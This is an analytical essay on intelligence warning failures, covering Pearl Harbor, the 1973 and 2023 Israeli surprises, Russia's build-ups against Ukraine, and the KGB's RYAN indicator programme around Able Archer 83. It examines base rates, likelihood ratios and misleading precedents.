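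Blum and Paté-Cornell chose these numbers more than seventy years after the attack. They write that only their own "sense of history" justifies the costs, since they found no document in which American commanders weighed a strike on Oahu against the trouble of sending the fleet to sea. The figures for silence have more support from the period. In March 1941 two American commanders in Hawaii, Martin and Bellinger, wrote that a fast raiding force might arrive without any warning from intelligence. But converting that statement into a value of 0.8 was a modern judgement, and a lower figure for the open ocean would have delayed the alert. The starting point was also wrong, because by 26 November the carriers had already left their home ports for an anchorage in the Kuril Islands, from which they sailed for Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that an analyst cannot learn from such a model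 that its inputs are mistaken.

The reconstruction is most useful for separating two judgements that the Office of Naval Intelligence treated as one. The Office may have been right that the carriers were probably at home, but it did not follow that the fleet could safely stay in harbour. However, a commander who applied the cost ratio to every unexplained silence would have sent the fleet to sea during nearly all of the dozen earlier ones, losing training each time.

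Only sources other than radio could have given better evidence. Air patrols far enough from Oahu might have found the carriers, and in August 1941 Martin had written that a successful defence depended on finding them before they launched. The Navy also knew that Japanese diplomatic posts were burning their codes, which embassies seldom do in normal times, but according to Copple it did not tell Army intelligence in Hawaii. On the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft at 7:02. The officer on duty took them for the American B-17 bombers that were due from the mainland, and he told the operators to disregard them and did not radio the aircraft to check.

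### The October war of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Egyptian troops had gathered at the Suez Canal for a large exercise called Tahrir 41, and they crossed the canal from there. Egypt had been holding Tahrir exercises since the late 1960s, and each rehearsed an invasion across the canal. According to Copple, they were meant to accustom Israeli intelligence to a yearly surge of troops. About a week before the war, Egypt announced a call-up of reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October it publicly announced that it had released 20,000 of them.

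Israeli military intelligence saw most of this. On 5 October it circulated a review listing many warning signs in Egypt and Syria, but paragraph 40 said that Egypt had probably not changed its view of the military balance, and that the probability it meant to resume fighting was therefore low. Five of the research division's six senior analysts on the two countries thought war was certain or highly likely, but the officials who read the review did not know that.

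Analysts had two reasons besides the precedents to believe that Egypt was only holding an exercise. One was a theory Israelis called "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israeli counter-attacks deep inside Egypt. The other was the quiet at Egyptian airfields. Egypt's Soviet-derived doctrine was to open a war with a bombing campaign, so Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, watched the airfields for signs of one. But Egypt had decided that its air force would lose too many aircraft and planned to start with the canal crossing instead. The lack of preparations for an air campaign was therefore almost no evidence against the war Egypt had planned, although it was strong evidence against one that opened with bombing.

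American analysts reached the same conclusion. Charles Allen, a CIA analyst, told a conference that he had helped write an assessment on 4 October that called major hostilities unlikely (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). The next day's assessment said that Egypt's exercises "do not appear to be preparations for an offensive against Israel", according to The Jerusalem Post's *CIA declassified intel files reveal briefings on Israel* (2016). *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a chapter of the official history of the US defence secretary's office, reports that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Israeli government had all reassured Secretary of State Henry Kissinger.

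The four reassurances were not independent, so they were weaker evidence than their number suggests. Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, quotes Ray Cline, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, as saying a few weeks after the war began that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis who brainwashed themselves".

Rezk also argues that British and American analysts understood why Egypt might start a war it could not win, but discounted the motive because they held its army in such low regard. This disputes the usual account, given later by Kissinger, which blames a failure to imagine that a country would start such a war to restore its self-respect. The documents Rezk examined show analysts describing almost exactly that. In May 1973 the State Department's bureau wrote that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, seemed close to deciding that only limited fighting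 could break the diplomatic deadlock.

The annual exercise could explain the troops, but not why the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria on 4 October. Israel also had covert sources in Egypt, known as the "special means", that might have shown what Egyptian commanders were telling one another. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) recounts that Yoel Porat, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, urged Zeira to switch them on. Zeira refused because he feared Egypt would discover them. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, later ruled that keeping such sources hidden was not an end in itself.

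Israel might have hesitated to mobilise even if it had read the exercise correctly. A full call-up of reserves would have damaged the economy and might have alarmed Egypt and Syria into preparing for war. The Washington Institute quotes Mordechai Gazit, a senior aide to Prime Minister Golda Meir, as blaming excessive trust in the standing army rather than the Concept.

### The alert of May 1973

In the usual account, Egypt and Syria were also about to attack in April or May 1973, about five months before they did, but backed down after Israel took measures that included calling up some reserves. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) argues from the minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings that this is largely wrong. According to the paper, Israeli leaders did not think war was imminent, their preparations were for the following months, and they had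 called up the reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

The arrival in Egypt of Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft did worry the Israelis, because it seemed to meet the Concept's condition for war. The government told the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer. This forecast was good, but Israel largely ignored it in September and October.

The May episode illustrates the feedback problem, because the record shows a spring build-up followed by no war whether Israel deterred an attack or Egypt never planned one. An analyst should have taken the same signs more seriously in October only if Israel had deterred an attack in May. If Israeli leaders never thought war was imminent, there was no alert to judge right or wrong. The reserve call-up could also have misled an Egyptian analyst, who might have mistaken parade preparations for preparations for war.

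### Israel, 7 October 2023

At about 6:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023, Hamas, which governed Gaza, fired a large rocket barrage and sent thousands of fighters into southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. The night before, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, had noticed members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force activating Israeli SIM cards. The agency had got trackable cards into Gaza because their activation might precede a raid.

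The Shin Bet published a summary of its own investigation in March 2025. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that 45 SIM cards were switched on one after another between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. Agents dismissed the activity because a similar number had been switched on during the same period a year earlier. In a message that night, the agency's southern region called the activity "not unusual" and referred to similar tests by Hamas the previous year, according to JNS's *Shin Bet dismissed Hamas SIM card warning hours before Oct 7*.

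Accounts differ on how closely the precedent matched. *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (Ilnai, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with current and former officers, says that far more cards were activated that night than before, and over a wider area. The army and the Shin Bet have denied an early report of 1,000 cards and say there were dozens. If Ilnai's sources are right, the analysts disregarded a difference in scale, but if the Shin Bet's summary is right, they could not have told the two Octobers apart by the number of cards.

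The precedents were common enough to be persuasive. Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* recounts that officials discussing the cards that evening noted that such activity occurred in Gaza every few weeks. Suppose it had happened every three weeks for two years, about 35 times, and no attack had ever followed. Even if each activation had carried an 8% chance of an attack, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing no attack in 35 activations. Such a record is therefore too short to rule out a danger that most commanders would think worth waking people for. The calculation also assumes that every activation carries the same risk, and an attacker can make sure that one of them is different.

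Drills like these are also poor grounds for reassurance because they prepare the force for the attack. In the months before October, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, studied Hamas's exercises and concluded that its fighters were rehearsing a real plan for a large-scale raid. Israel had obtained the plan and called it "Jericho Wall". The intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, dismissed the scenario as imaginary and the exercises as showmanship. If the Unit 8200 analyst was right, each exercise explained as another drill was also evidence that Hamas was getting better at the attack.

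### The phones that did not disappear

Southern Command's warning model relied less on the SIM cards than on the Nukhba's ordinary phones. According to Ilnai's 2024 account, officers expected these phones to drop off the network before a raid, when the Nukhba would go down into tunnels leading towards the border fence. At about three in the morning the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, heard that the phones were still in range. His intelligence officer told him that Hamas seemed to be on heightened alert, but could not say why.

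This reassurance depended entirely on the tunnel assumption. If officers expected the phones to vanish several hours before 95% of raids, and all to stay on during an ordinary night, then phones still in range would be 20 times as probable without a raid as with one. That would cut the odds of attack by a factor of 20. But the fighters came above ground, carrying phones. Phones in range are about as probable before that kind of attack as on any other night, so they should not have changed the odds.

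The evidence may also have been thinner than Southern Command believed. Ilnai describes the phones as closely monitored and says that ordinary fighters received their orders only at about four in the morning. But Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the army's investigators found that Unit 8200 had deliberately not tracked lower-ranking Hamas members and that Hamas had told hundreds of its men by Friday evening. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* lists operatives entering tunnels among the signs detected that night. If so, part of the expected pattern appeared, and the reassuring report either missed it or was given more weight.

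The army's planners had also underestimated the size of a possible attack. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that they expected a ground assault through at most eight points on the border, whereas Hamas used more than 60 routes. The few precautions taken that night suited the smaller attack they expected. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, wrote himself a note not to assume the signs meant nothing, then asked for troops at a beach and at the mouth of a known tunnel.

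### Five signs and a quiet border

The army's investigators counted five warning signs that evening and night, among them the SIM cards and suspicious activity around Hamas's rockets. Intelligence officers found a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before. Separate precedents for each sign are weaker evidence of routine activity than a precedent for all five on the same night. If five unrelated things each happen on one night in twenty, all five will happen together on about one night in three million. That figure means little if the signs share a cause, and the officers had a possible one. A leak from an Israeli cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders, so Hamas might have been bracing for an Israeli attack.

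That was a reasonable alternative cause, and it would have produced many of the same indicators. According to the army's own inquiries, analysts attributed the night's unusual activity either to an exercise or to fear of an Israeli move. But the leak was a weaker explanation for the quiet at the border. Hamas had organised violent protests at the fence on Fridays throughout the summer, yet Friday 6 October was so quiet that one duty officer had nothing to put in his daily report. Some commanders took the calm as a reason to relax. Like the silence of the Japanese carriers, the calm was probable both if nothing was happening and if someone wanted it to seem that nothing was happening.

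At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet alerted other agencies that the SIM card activations, together with other signs, could point to offensive action by Hamas. At 3:30 Finkelman mentioned a possible surprise raid in a briefing to senior officers, according to Israel National News' *October 7 invasion*. Officials then decided to act quietly. Moving tanks or waking whole units might have led Hamas to conclude that Israel could see the SIM cards, or to expect an Israeli strike and attack first. Ilnai's 2026 account quotes a former officer who thought Halevi used the protection of sources partly to keep control of decisions, so the motive is disputed. Either way, the indicator's value made officials reluctant to act on it. Half a century earlier, the Agranat Commission had found that a source is of little help in the emergency it exists for if its warnings cannot be used.

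Telling the drill from the attack would have taken a closer look. The army could have compared the night with October 2022 on more than the number of SIM cards, moved a surveillance drone earlier, or asked the people who knew the Jericho Wall plan what the last hours before an attack would look like. Ynetnews reports that investigators thought an alert would probably have followed if one authority had had all the information. In November 2025, an expert panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman went further, finding that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", as quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*.

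### Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

Russia massed troops near Ukraine twice within a year. In March and April 2021 it sent about 100,000 soldiers to the border and to occupied Crimea. On 22 April its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, declared the exercise a success and ordered them back to their bases, though much of their heavy equipment stayed behind. A second build-up began that autumn. In February 2022 Russia held a large joint exercise in Belarus, not far from Kyiv. On 15 February it announced that some units had finished their drills and were going home, and nine days later it invaded.

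Analysts had a strong precedent for treating the activity as routine, since it had involved the same army in the same places less than a year before. American and British intelligence nevertheless warned of an invasion about three months ahead. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) cites reports that the American warnings described what followed in remarkable detail and included a prediction that President Vladimir Putin would decide at the last minute.

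Troop numbers alone could not have distinguished the two build-ups, even though the second was larger. Copple gives weight to the field hospitals that appeared near the border in the last days before the invasion, but armies also take field hospitals on exercises, so they are weaker evidence than they might seem. In late January 2022 Reuters cited American officials as saying that Russia had moved blood supplies towards Ukraine. Blood would be a better indicator. Refrigerated red cells keep for about six weeks, and an exercise produces few casualties who need them, so a general who only wants to look threatening has little reason to send them.

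Ukraine's deputy defence minister denied the Reuters report, however, and a report of a blood delivery is much weaker evidence than a confirmed delivery, because people may be mistaken about the blood or have reasons to talk about it. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an invasion at 20%, and armies bring blood to nine wars in ten but only one exercise in fifty. A confirmed delivery has a likelihood ratio of 45 and raises the chance to 92%. If every real delivery is reported, and a false report appears in one in ten build-ups without blood, the ratio for a report is only about 8, and the chance rises to 66%.

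The detail of the American warnings suggests that the United States had information about Russian plans as well as photographs of Russian camps. The sources remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. A warning system trained on satellite images from Ukraine would learn to associate the successful warning with troop counts and field hospitals, even though that success may have depended on information the system never had.

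Other governments saw many of the same signs but drew a different conclusion. Ikani writes that Paris and Berlin remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the false American intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war and the surprise over the fall of Kabul in 2021. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. French officers had also judged that conquering Ukraine would not be worthwhile for Russia and, much like the analysts of 1973, expected their adversary to judge it the same way.

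Nobody outside the Russian leadership knows for certain what the build-up of spring 2021 was for. It may have been a threat, a rehearsal, or a real plan that Putin put off. The two build-ups therefore don't divide clearly into an "exercise" and an "attack", for the same reason that the Israeli alert of May 1973 is hard to classify.

### What cases of surprise can prove

These four cases are misleading as a group because all of them ended in an attack. Historians study Tahrir 41 because war followed, and nobody holds an inquiry into an exercise that no attack followed. But the routine explanation was right for the earlier Tahrirs, for the SIM activations before October 2023, for most or all of the periods in which American analysts lost the Japanese carriers, and perhaps for the spring of 2021. An analyst who always gave that explanation would have had an excellent record until the attack.

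Case studies of surprise attacks provide evidence for only half of a likelihood ratio. They can show that troops gathered, phones came on and radios fell silent before an attack, but not how often those things happen when no attack follows, which a forecaster needs to know. In the worked example, only about one build-up in 71 came from attack preparation. A historian who studied only that one would conclude that the indicator was clear and the analyst was to blame.

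Alerts that come to nothing are the other half of the problem. In 2023, some months before the attack, Gaza Division officers judged that a group of militants was about to strike. The division commander, Avi Rosenfeld, put the whole sector on high alert, with special forces in ambush positions and helicopters overhead. No attack came. On the night of 6 October he had the report about the SIM cards and did not raise the alert. This does not prove that the earlier false alarm influenced his decision, and Ilnai suggests another explanation, that Rosenfeld relied on Shin Bet and military intelligence assessments. But inquiries after a disaster seldom examine how often the staff had prepared for an attack that did not happen.

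Comparing an attack with a similar quiet episode by the same adversary is more informative. Examples of such pairs are October 2022 and October 2023 in Gaza, Tahrir 41 and the exercises before it, and the two Russian build-ups. The army, the terrain and much of the observer's equipment are the same in both episodes, so any remaining difference may be an indicator that separates attack from routine. There are few such pairs, though, and the quiet episode is usually less well documented. Comparing the SIM cards properly would require knowing whether Hamas's rocket crews also moved in October 2022 and whether the Friday protests also stopped.

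Inquiries have their own biases, since investigators know how events turned out and may belong to the organisation under investigation. The Shin Bet's summary partly blamed government policy for Hamas's growing strength, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office replied that the agency's chief should have woken him. Each side had an interest in how alarming the signs looked in retrospect. Many details of the night come from anonymous officers speaking to journalists, which is why accounts differ even on whether anyone saw fighters enter a tunnel.

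Copple draws a lesson about planning from the surprises of 1941 and 1973. Some officers in the US Defense Department expect the intelligence agencies to provide "unambiguous warning", meaning a clear signal that war is certain, which comes late but in time for final preparations. Copple once watched planners argue for more than ninety minutes about what would count as such a signal, and they ended up disagreeing more than when they started. Copple therefore recommends that plans start from ambiguous warning, based on an adversary's posture and readiness to attack. This is a strong argument against plans that work only if the last signal is clear, because an attacker has good reason to prevent that.

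Copple writes that for every Ukraine there have been dozens of surprises, but this is weak evidence of how often warning fails because it leaves out the crises that passed quietly. Planning from ambiguous warning is also harder than advice to do so may suggest, since ambiguous signals are far more common than attacks. Forces that respond to every such signal will spend a great deal of time on alert and may show the adversary how they respond.

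Ikani objects to calling a warning simply a success or a failure, and instead scores it on whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether decision-makers took it seriously. Each dimension has five grades, from full success to complete failure. The scheme helps to distinguish the cases here. In 1973 Israel's analysts had the evidence, and most of the senior specialists on Egypt and Syria read it correctly, but their view did not reach the people who had to decide. American warnings about Ukraine did well on all three dimensions in Washington, but did badly in Paris and Berlin on whether decision-makers took them seriously. Ikani counts the American warning as a success even though the invasion went ahead.

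Ikani's typology is less helpful with confounded indicators because it requires knowing whether the threat was real. Ikani acknowledges part of this difficulty, quoting an earlier writer's remark that most successful warnings look like false alarms because they give leaders time to prevent the attack. The typology was also built from well-documented cases. Ikani illustrates it with three of them, the British response to COVID-19, Russian interference in the 2016 American election, and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. In each, the danger had already materialised.

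A correct warning may also lead to little action. A former American intelligence officer notes in The Cipher Brief that the most important sanctions on Russia, and most of the weapons for Ukraine, came only after the invasion. The writer blames incentives, because an official who acts on a warning that turns out to be wrong suffers visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a correct one spreads across an institution.

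Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, leaders interpret it through their existing beliefs, and reforms that reduce one kind of error tend to increase another. He concluded that states should expect some surprises and arrange their defences to survive them. The low base rate of attacks supports this view.

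Surprise is inevitable over many crises, but that does not excuse every particular surprise. The Turgeman panel thought that the attack of 7 October could have met a prepared defence. The army's investigators concluded that the army could have raised readiness that night without giving away its sources. They could say this without establishing that the drill explanation was wrong. The division had 671 soldiers on duty for the holiday, and 157 of them died in the fighting. Having them awake and at their posts before dawn would have been a very small burden, even if the SIM cards had again meant only a drill.

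## The KGB's computerised search for signs of a nuclear attack

Israel's analysts in 1973 and 2023 mistook attack preparations for exercises. The opposite error, mistaking exercises and other ordinary business for attack preparations, is harder to study because no attack follows to prompt an inquiry. Operation RYAN is an exception. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, used computers and a long list of indicators to try to detect a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO before the missiles were launched. The name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents call it VRYAN, with a V for "surprise".

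In May 1981, at a closed conference of KGB officers attended by the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, told foreign intelligence that its main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The National Security Archive (2018), an American research group that publishes declassified documents, obtained the text of the speech from Ukraine. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a monograph for the CIA, traces part of the Soviet anxiety about a surprise attack to memories of the German one in 1941.

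Soviet officials also had a practical reason to look for early signs. By 1983 their radars and satellites could give about half an hour's warning of missiles fired from the United States. But NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations would cut the warning for Moscow to about eight minutes, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The KGB believed that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself, and its officers hoped to notice signs during that time.

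### A score for the balance of power

Accounts of RYAN describe two easily confused uses of computers that share a name. The older was a model the KGB developed in the mid-1970s to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall military, economic and political balance between the two sides. The Advisory Board reports that it had 40,000 weighted elements, based on the factors Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

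The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, would have preferred 70, and treated 40 as the danger line. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

This score rested on the premise that the United States might strike if it got far enough ahead, so at most Soviet leaders could use it to help estimate the prior probability of an attack, not to detect preparations for one. A bad harvest or a shortage of foreign currency could lower it without any change in American intentions. Nobody could check the danger line of 40 either, since no nuclear power had ever launched a first strike on another.

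The second planned use of computers was to process reports of indicators. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles uses East German and Czechoslovak archives to show that this system was still a research project in 1983. In early October that year, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the Stasi, East Germany's security service, that the fundamental decisions had "yet to be taken". In 1986, Warsaw Pact intelligence officials still thought the technology needed significant improvement. If the two projects were separate, as the descriptions suggest, a computer was already scoring national power during the crisis of 1983, but none was reliably weighing the signs of an attack.

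### The catalogue of indicators

In 1984 the KGB sent the Stasi a summary catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*, covering politics, military forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer put the number of indicators at 292 in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated Stasi files with commentary, though Miles dates the final list of 292 to 1986. The KGB and the Stasi had wanted agents who could report an American decision to attack, but the Stasi admitted in a 1986 report that they had not managed this. The catalogue was a substitute for such agents and consisted largely of things an officer could see from the street or read in a newspaper.

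Many entries had obvious innocent causes.

| Entry in the catalogue | Ordinary causes |
|---|---|
| Many official cars parked at the White House | A budget dispute, a reception, a crisis in some other part of the world |
| Government staff working in the evenings and on Sundays | A deadline in Congress, unfilled posts, a foreign visit |
| A mass campaign for blood donors | A seasonal shortage, a recent disaster, an annual appeal |
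| Closure of the largest museums | Repairs, a strike, a lack of money |

A crisis abroad is a confounder for the first two entries, so an analyst who already knew about the crisis would have learned little more from counting cars. Blood drives and museum repairs mostly have causes unrelated to war. Civilian donor campaigns go on all the time, unlike Russia's reported movement of blood supplies towards Ukraine in 2022.

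Other entries were much better indicators. Few things except an exercise or preparation for an attack would lead a military to take nuclear bombs out of storage and load them on aircraft that were not normally on alert, or to send missile submarines to sea in a rush. Nate Jones, a commentator in Schaefer and colleagues, argues that the full catalogue makes the programme look more rational than the shorter list historians had before.

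The KGB did consider exercises as an alternative cause. Two entries, on unusual activity at NATO headquarters and on more frequent intelligence summaries, exclude activity connected with a large NATO command exercise. But the KGB also listed extensive exercises as a sign of attack, and warned that NATO might keep units at high readiness "under the pretext" of an exercise. The entry on museums adds that the authorities might give repairs as an excuse. A directive to KGB stations in February 1983 said that a real attack would probably come under the guise of manoeuvres or training.

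Soviet planners had reason to suspect that an exercise could be cover for an attack, because the Warsaw Pact had used one that way when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Anyone who expects every innocent explanation to be a disguise can no longer use such explanations to rule out an attack. But as in the worked example of a border build-up, this does not make an attack likely. The KGB had to believe the danger was already high to be alarmed by an exercise, and Andropov had given it that estimate in 1981.

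How the KGB meant to combine the entries is unclear. Benjamin Fischer, commenting on the Stasi files in Schaefer and colleagues, finds no sign that either the KGB or the Stasi ranked the indicators, gave them numerical weights or decided how many would add up to a warning. Such rules matter a great deal with a list this long, because some indicators will appear by chance. By 1986 the Stasi could observe 226 of them to some degree. If each appeared by chance in one fortnight out of fifty, independently of the others, an ordinary fortnight would produce four or five, and only about one fortnight in a hundred would produce none. In practice they would not be independent, because a single exercise or crisis could set off dozens at once.

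### Reporting to order

The KGB collected its indicators through residencies, its stations in Soviet embassies abroad. It sent them the first RYAN instructions in November 1981. The Advisory Board reports that the KGB's planners had asked for more time to write the instructions, and that some officers in the field blamed the short deadline for poorly conceived requirements. The directive of February 1983 required residencies in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing.

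This last rule was statistically sound, since it would have recorded the quiet periods that histories of surprise attack leave out. But the London residency often failed to send its fortnightly report, and Moscow had to keep reminding it. If officers were more likely to skip a report when they had nothing to say, Britain would have looked busier to headquarters than it was.

The London officers also left their own opinions out of their reports. None of the political officers who worked on RYAN there believed an American attack was close, and two of them told the head of the residency so. The residency still sent whatever matched the requirements. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that officers had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it".

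In March 1984 the London residency sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked as strategically important, about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England. The officer responsible had taken the story from a British newspaper. In the same month a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. Someone also forwarded a story about a local campaign for blood donors, because the instructions asked for evidence of blood drives. Moscow praised this report as especially interesting.

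The instructions made such a report weaker evidence of war. An officer with no orders about blood drives would mention one only if it seemed strange, so the report would carry some weight, but an officer told to look for them will find one nearly every time. Suppose the British press carries a story about a blood appeal in 95% of ordinary fortnights and 99% of fortnights before a war. The likelihood ratio of each report is then about 1.04, and ten consecutive reports should raise the odds of war by about half. An analyst in Moscow who thought each report doubled the odds would raise them a thousandfold.

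The analyst in Moscow also had little chance of noticing that several reports had one origin. KGB field reports customarily left out specific sources, so a newspaper story could look like an agent's report. Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), the Czechoslovak service and later the East German service were collecting on the same subject, and all of them could read the same newspapers. Moscow sometimes sent its own alarming assessments back to London to encourage more reporting. The result was what the Advisory Board called a "self-reinforcing cycle" and Gordievsky called "a vicious circle", in which the leaders' worry produced more reports and the reports increased the worry.

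It is harder to say how long the cycle lasted. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, described RYAN as little more than regular reports that one country or another was not planning to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. That may be accurate for its later years, or for the residencies that did report when a fortnight had passed without warning signs.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It ended a larger series of manoeuvres, for which the United States had flown thousands of troops to Europe. In the scenario, the Soviet army invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes.

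The 1983 exercise had new features. Staff tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and sent messages that moved forces, on paper, from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert. Real preparations for a nuclear attack would have included much of this. For example, the exercise included consultation among allies about using nuclear weapons, which the KGB had told its residencies to treat as probable evidence of immediate preparation for an attack.

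The Soviet response was unusually strong. Warsaw Pact aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. The Advisory Board also reports that other flights were suspended from 4 to 10 November, that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and that some forces were on ten-minute readiness around the clock. Gordievsky recalled that Moscow sent an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, though no such alert had happened. One of the possible explanations it gave was that the countdown to a nuclear first strike had begun.

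Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The exercise ended on schedule. The Advisory Board later judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly but on instinct, since nobody had told them that the Soviet leadership might fear an attack.

### Whether Moscow was afraid

American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The Advisory Board disagreed six years later. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found it hard to judge how worried they had been. It thought Soviet forces might have been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO attack launched under cover of the exercise. The Board relied on the military measures, Gordievsky's testimony, secret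 speeches by Soviet officials, and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials.

Like the KGB, the Board had to work out what an adversary intended from what its forces were doing. A Soviet alert could have come from fear, but it could also have been a show of strength or a normal precaution during a large NATO exercise. Miles adds that missile crews heard another reason for their alert, the national holiday on 7 November. The Board's best argument against a show of strength was that Soviet commanders had ordered many of the steps to be taken secretly, and a secret measure cannot impress anyone. But armies also hide routine movements of nuclear weapons, so the secrecy doesn't prove that the alert came from fear.

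Miles and the historian Mark Kramer argue that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer was hiding an attack. East German military intelligence knew the scenario in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak report on the exercise is barely over a page long. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. A Soviet general staff officer recalled that the Soviets monitored NATO's nuclear release communications every hour and expected to recognise a real order. Such evidence could distinguish an exercise from an attack, unlike activity at car parks and blood drives.

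The sceptics also point to gaps in the evidence. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, spent its meeting of 15 November on domestic business, although it had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram in an archive, and KGB officers who were serving in Washington do not remember it. Kramer suggests Gordievsky misinterpreted reports of unfounded rumours.

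The timing of the Soviet alert is also in dispute. According to Miles, it ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. A frightened commander would have kept the alert going at that point. The Advisory Board wrote only that the alert had evidently ended by 11 November. If the earlier date is correct, it is among the strongest pieces of evidence for the sceptics' view.

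Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Most KGB files in Moscow remain closed, and the satellite states' services did not always know what Moscow thought. Retired officials have reasons to deny that they nearly panicked. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and away from the Kremlin, so a small group might have handled an alarm without the Politburo. However, his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits.

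Both sides cite the same general, Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces. In the interview published by the National Security Archive, he says that his forces went on combat alert and that the chief of the general staff constantly monitored the exercise. Miles quotes him as saying that Soviet commanders knew it was an exercise and not a plan for a nuclear strike. These statements are compatible, because a force can go on alert against a danger its commanders consider remote.

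The National Security Archive also published an analysis of NATO's 1983 exercises from a confidential journal of the Soviet general staff, dated February 1984. The analysis described training as hard to distinguish from real preparation for large-scale aggression. The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had said much the same in public the previous November. A confidential article for officers is less likely to have been propaganda than a public statement, though it may have followed the minister's lead.

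The two sides disagree less than the phrases "war scare" and "brink of nuclear war" suggest. The Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, and Miles accepts that tension was high and that some units raised their readiness. The evidence supports a real fear of war among some Soviet leaders and a cautious military reaction to Able Archer, but there is little evidence that those leaders expected an attack that week. Fischer, who had concluded in 1997 that the scare was real, later wrote in the commentary on the Stasi files that the stark language of the KGB cables had mesmerised many writers, including Fischer. In Fischer's later view, the Soviets were "nervous but not to the point of shaking in their boots".

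The Advisory Board's main complaint was about method: it wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation of the Soviet behaviour, estimate its probability, and separately estimate the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The danger of dismissing a genuine Soviet fear could then influence American policy even if analysts thought the fear unlikely. The advice is sensible, but the KGB had collected reports on nearly everything for a similar reason, because missing a nuclear attack would be catastrophic. The model of Pearl Harbor assumed that an alert did almost no harm. Between nuclear powers, however, an alert on one side is an indicator for the other, so a false alarm can do far more harm than the loss of a few days' training.

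### The influence of the model

Some evidence suggests that RYAN's output reached the Soviet leadership. According to the Advisory Board, the Politburo received a report from the computer model once a month. Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, wrote that information from the RYAN cables went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. Fischer notes that in early 1981, a few months before Andropov announced the alert, the KGB had used a computer program to prepare an estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War.

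None of this shows that the model changed a decision. The Advisory Board found that the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear", that it was apparently not tied to military plans, and that no contingency plans were based on its scores. The Board's review includes a claim that the Soviet Union would strike first within a few weeks if the score fell below 40, but the source of the claim is redacted in the declassified text. That prediction was never tested, since the last score reported was 45. No RYAN report from November 1983 has come to light either, so historians cannot tell what the system contributed during Able Archer.

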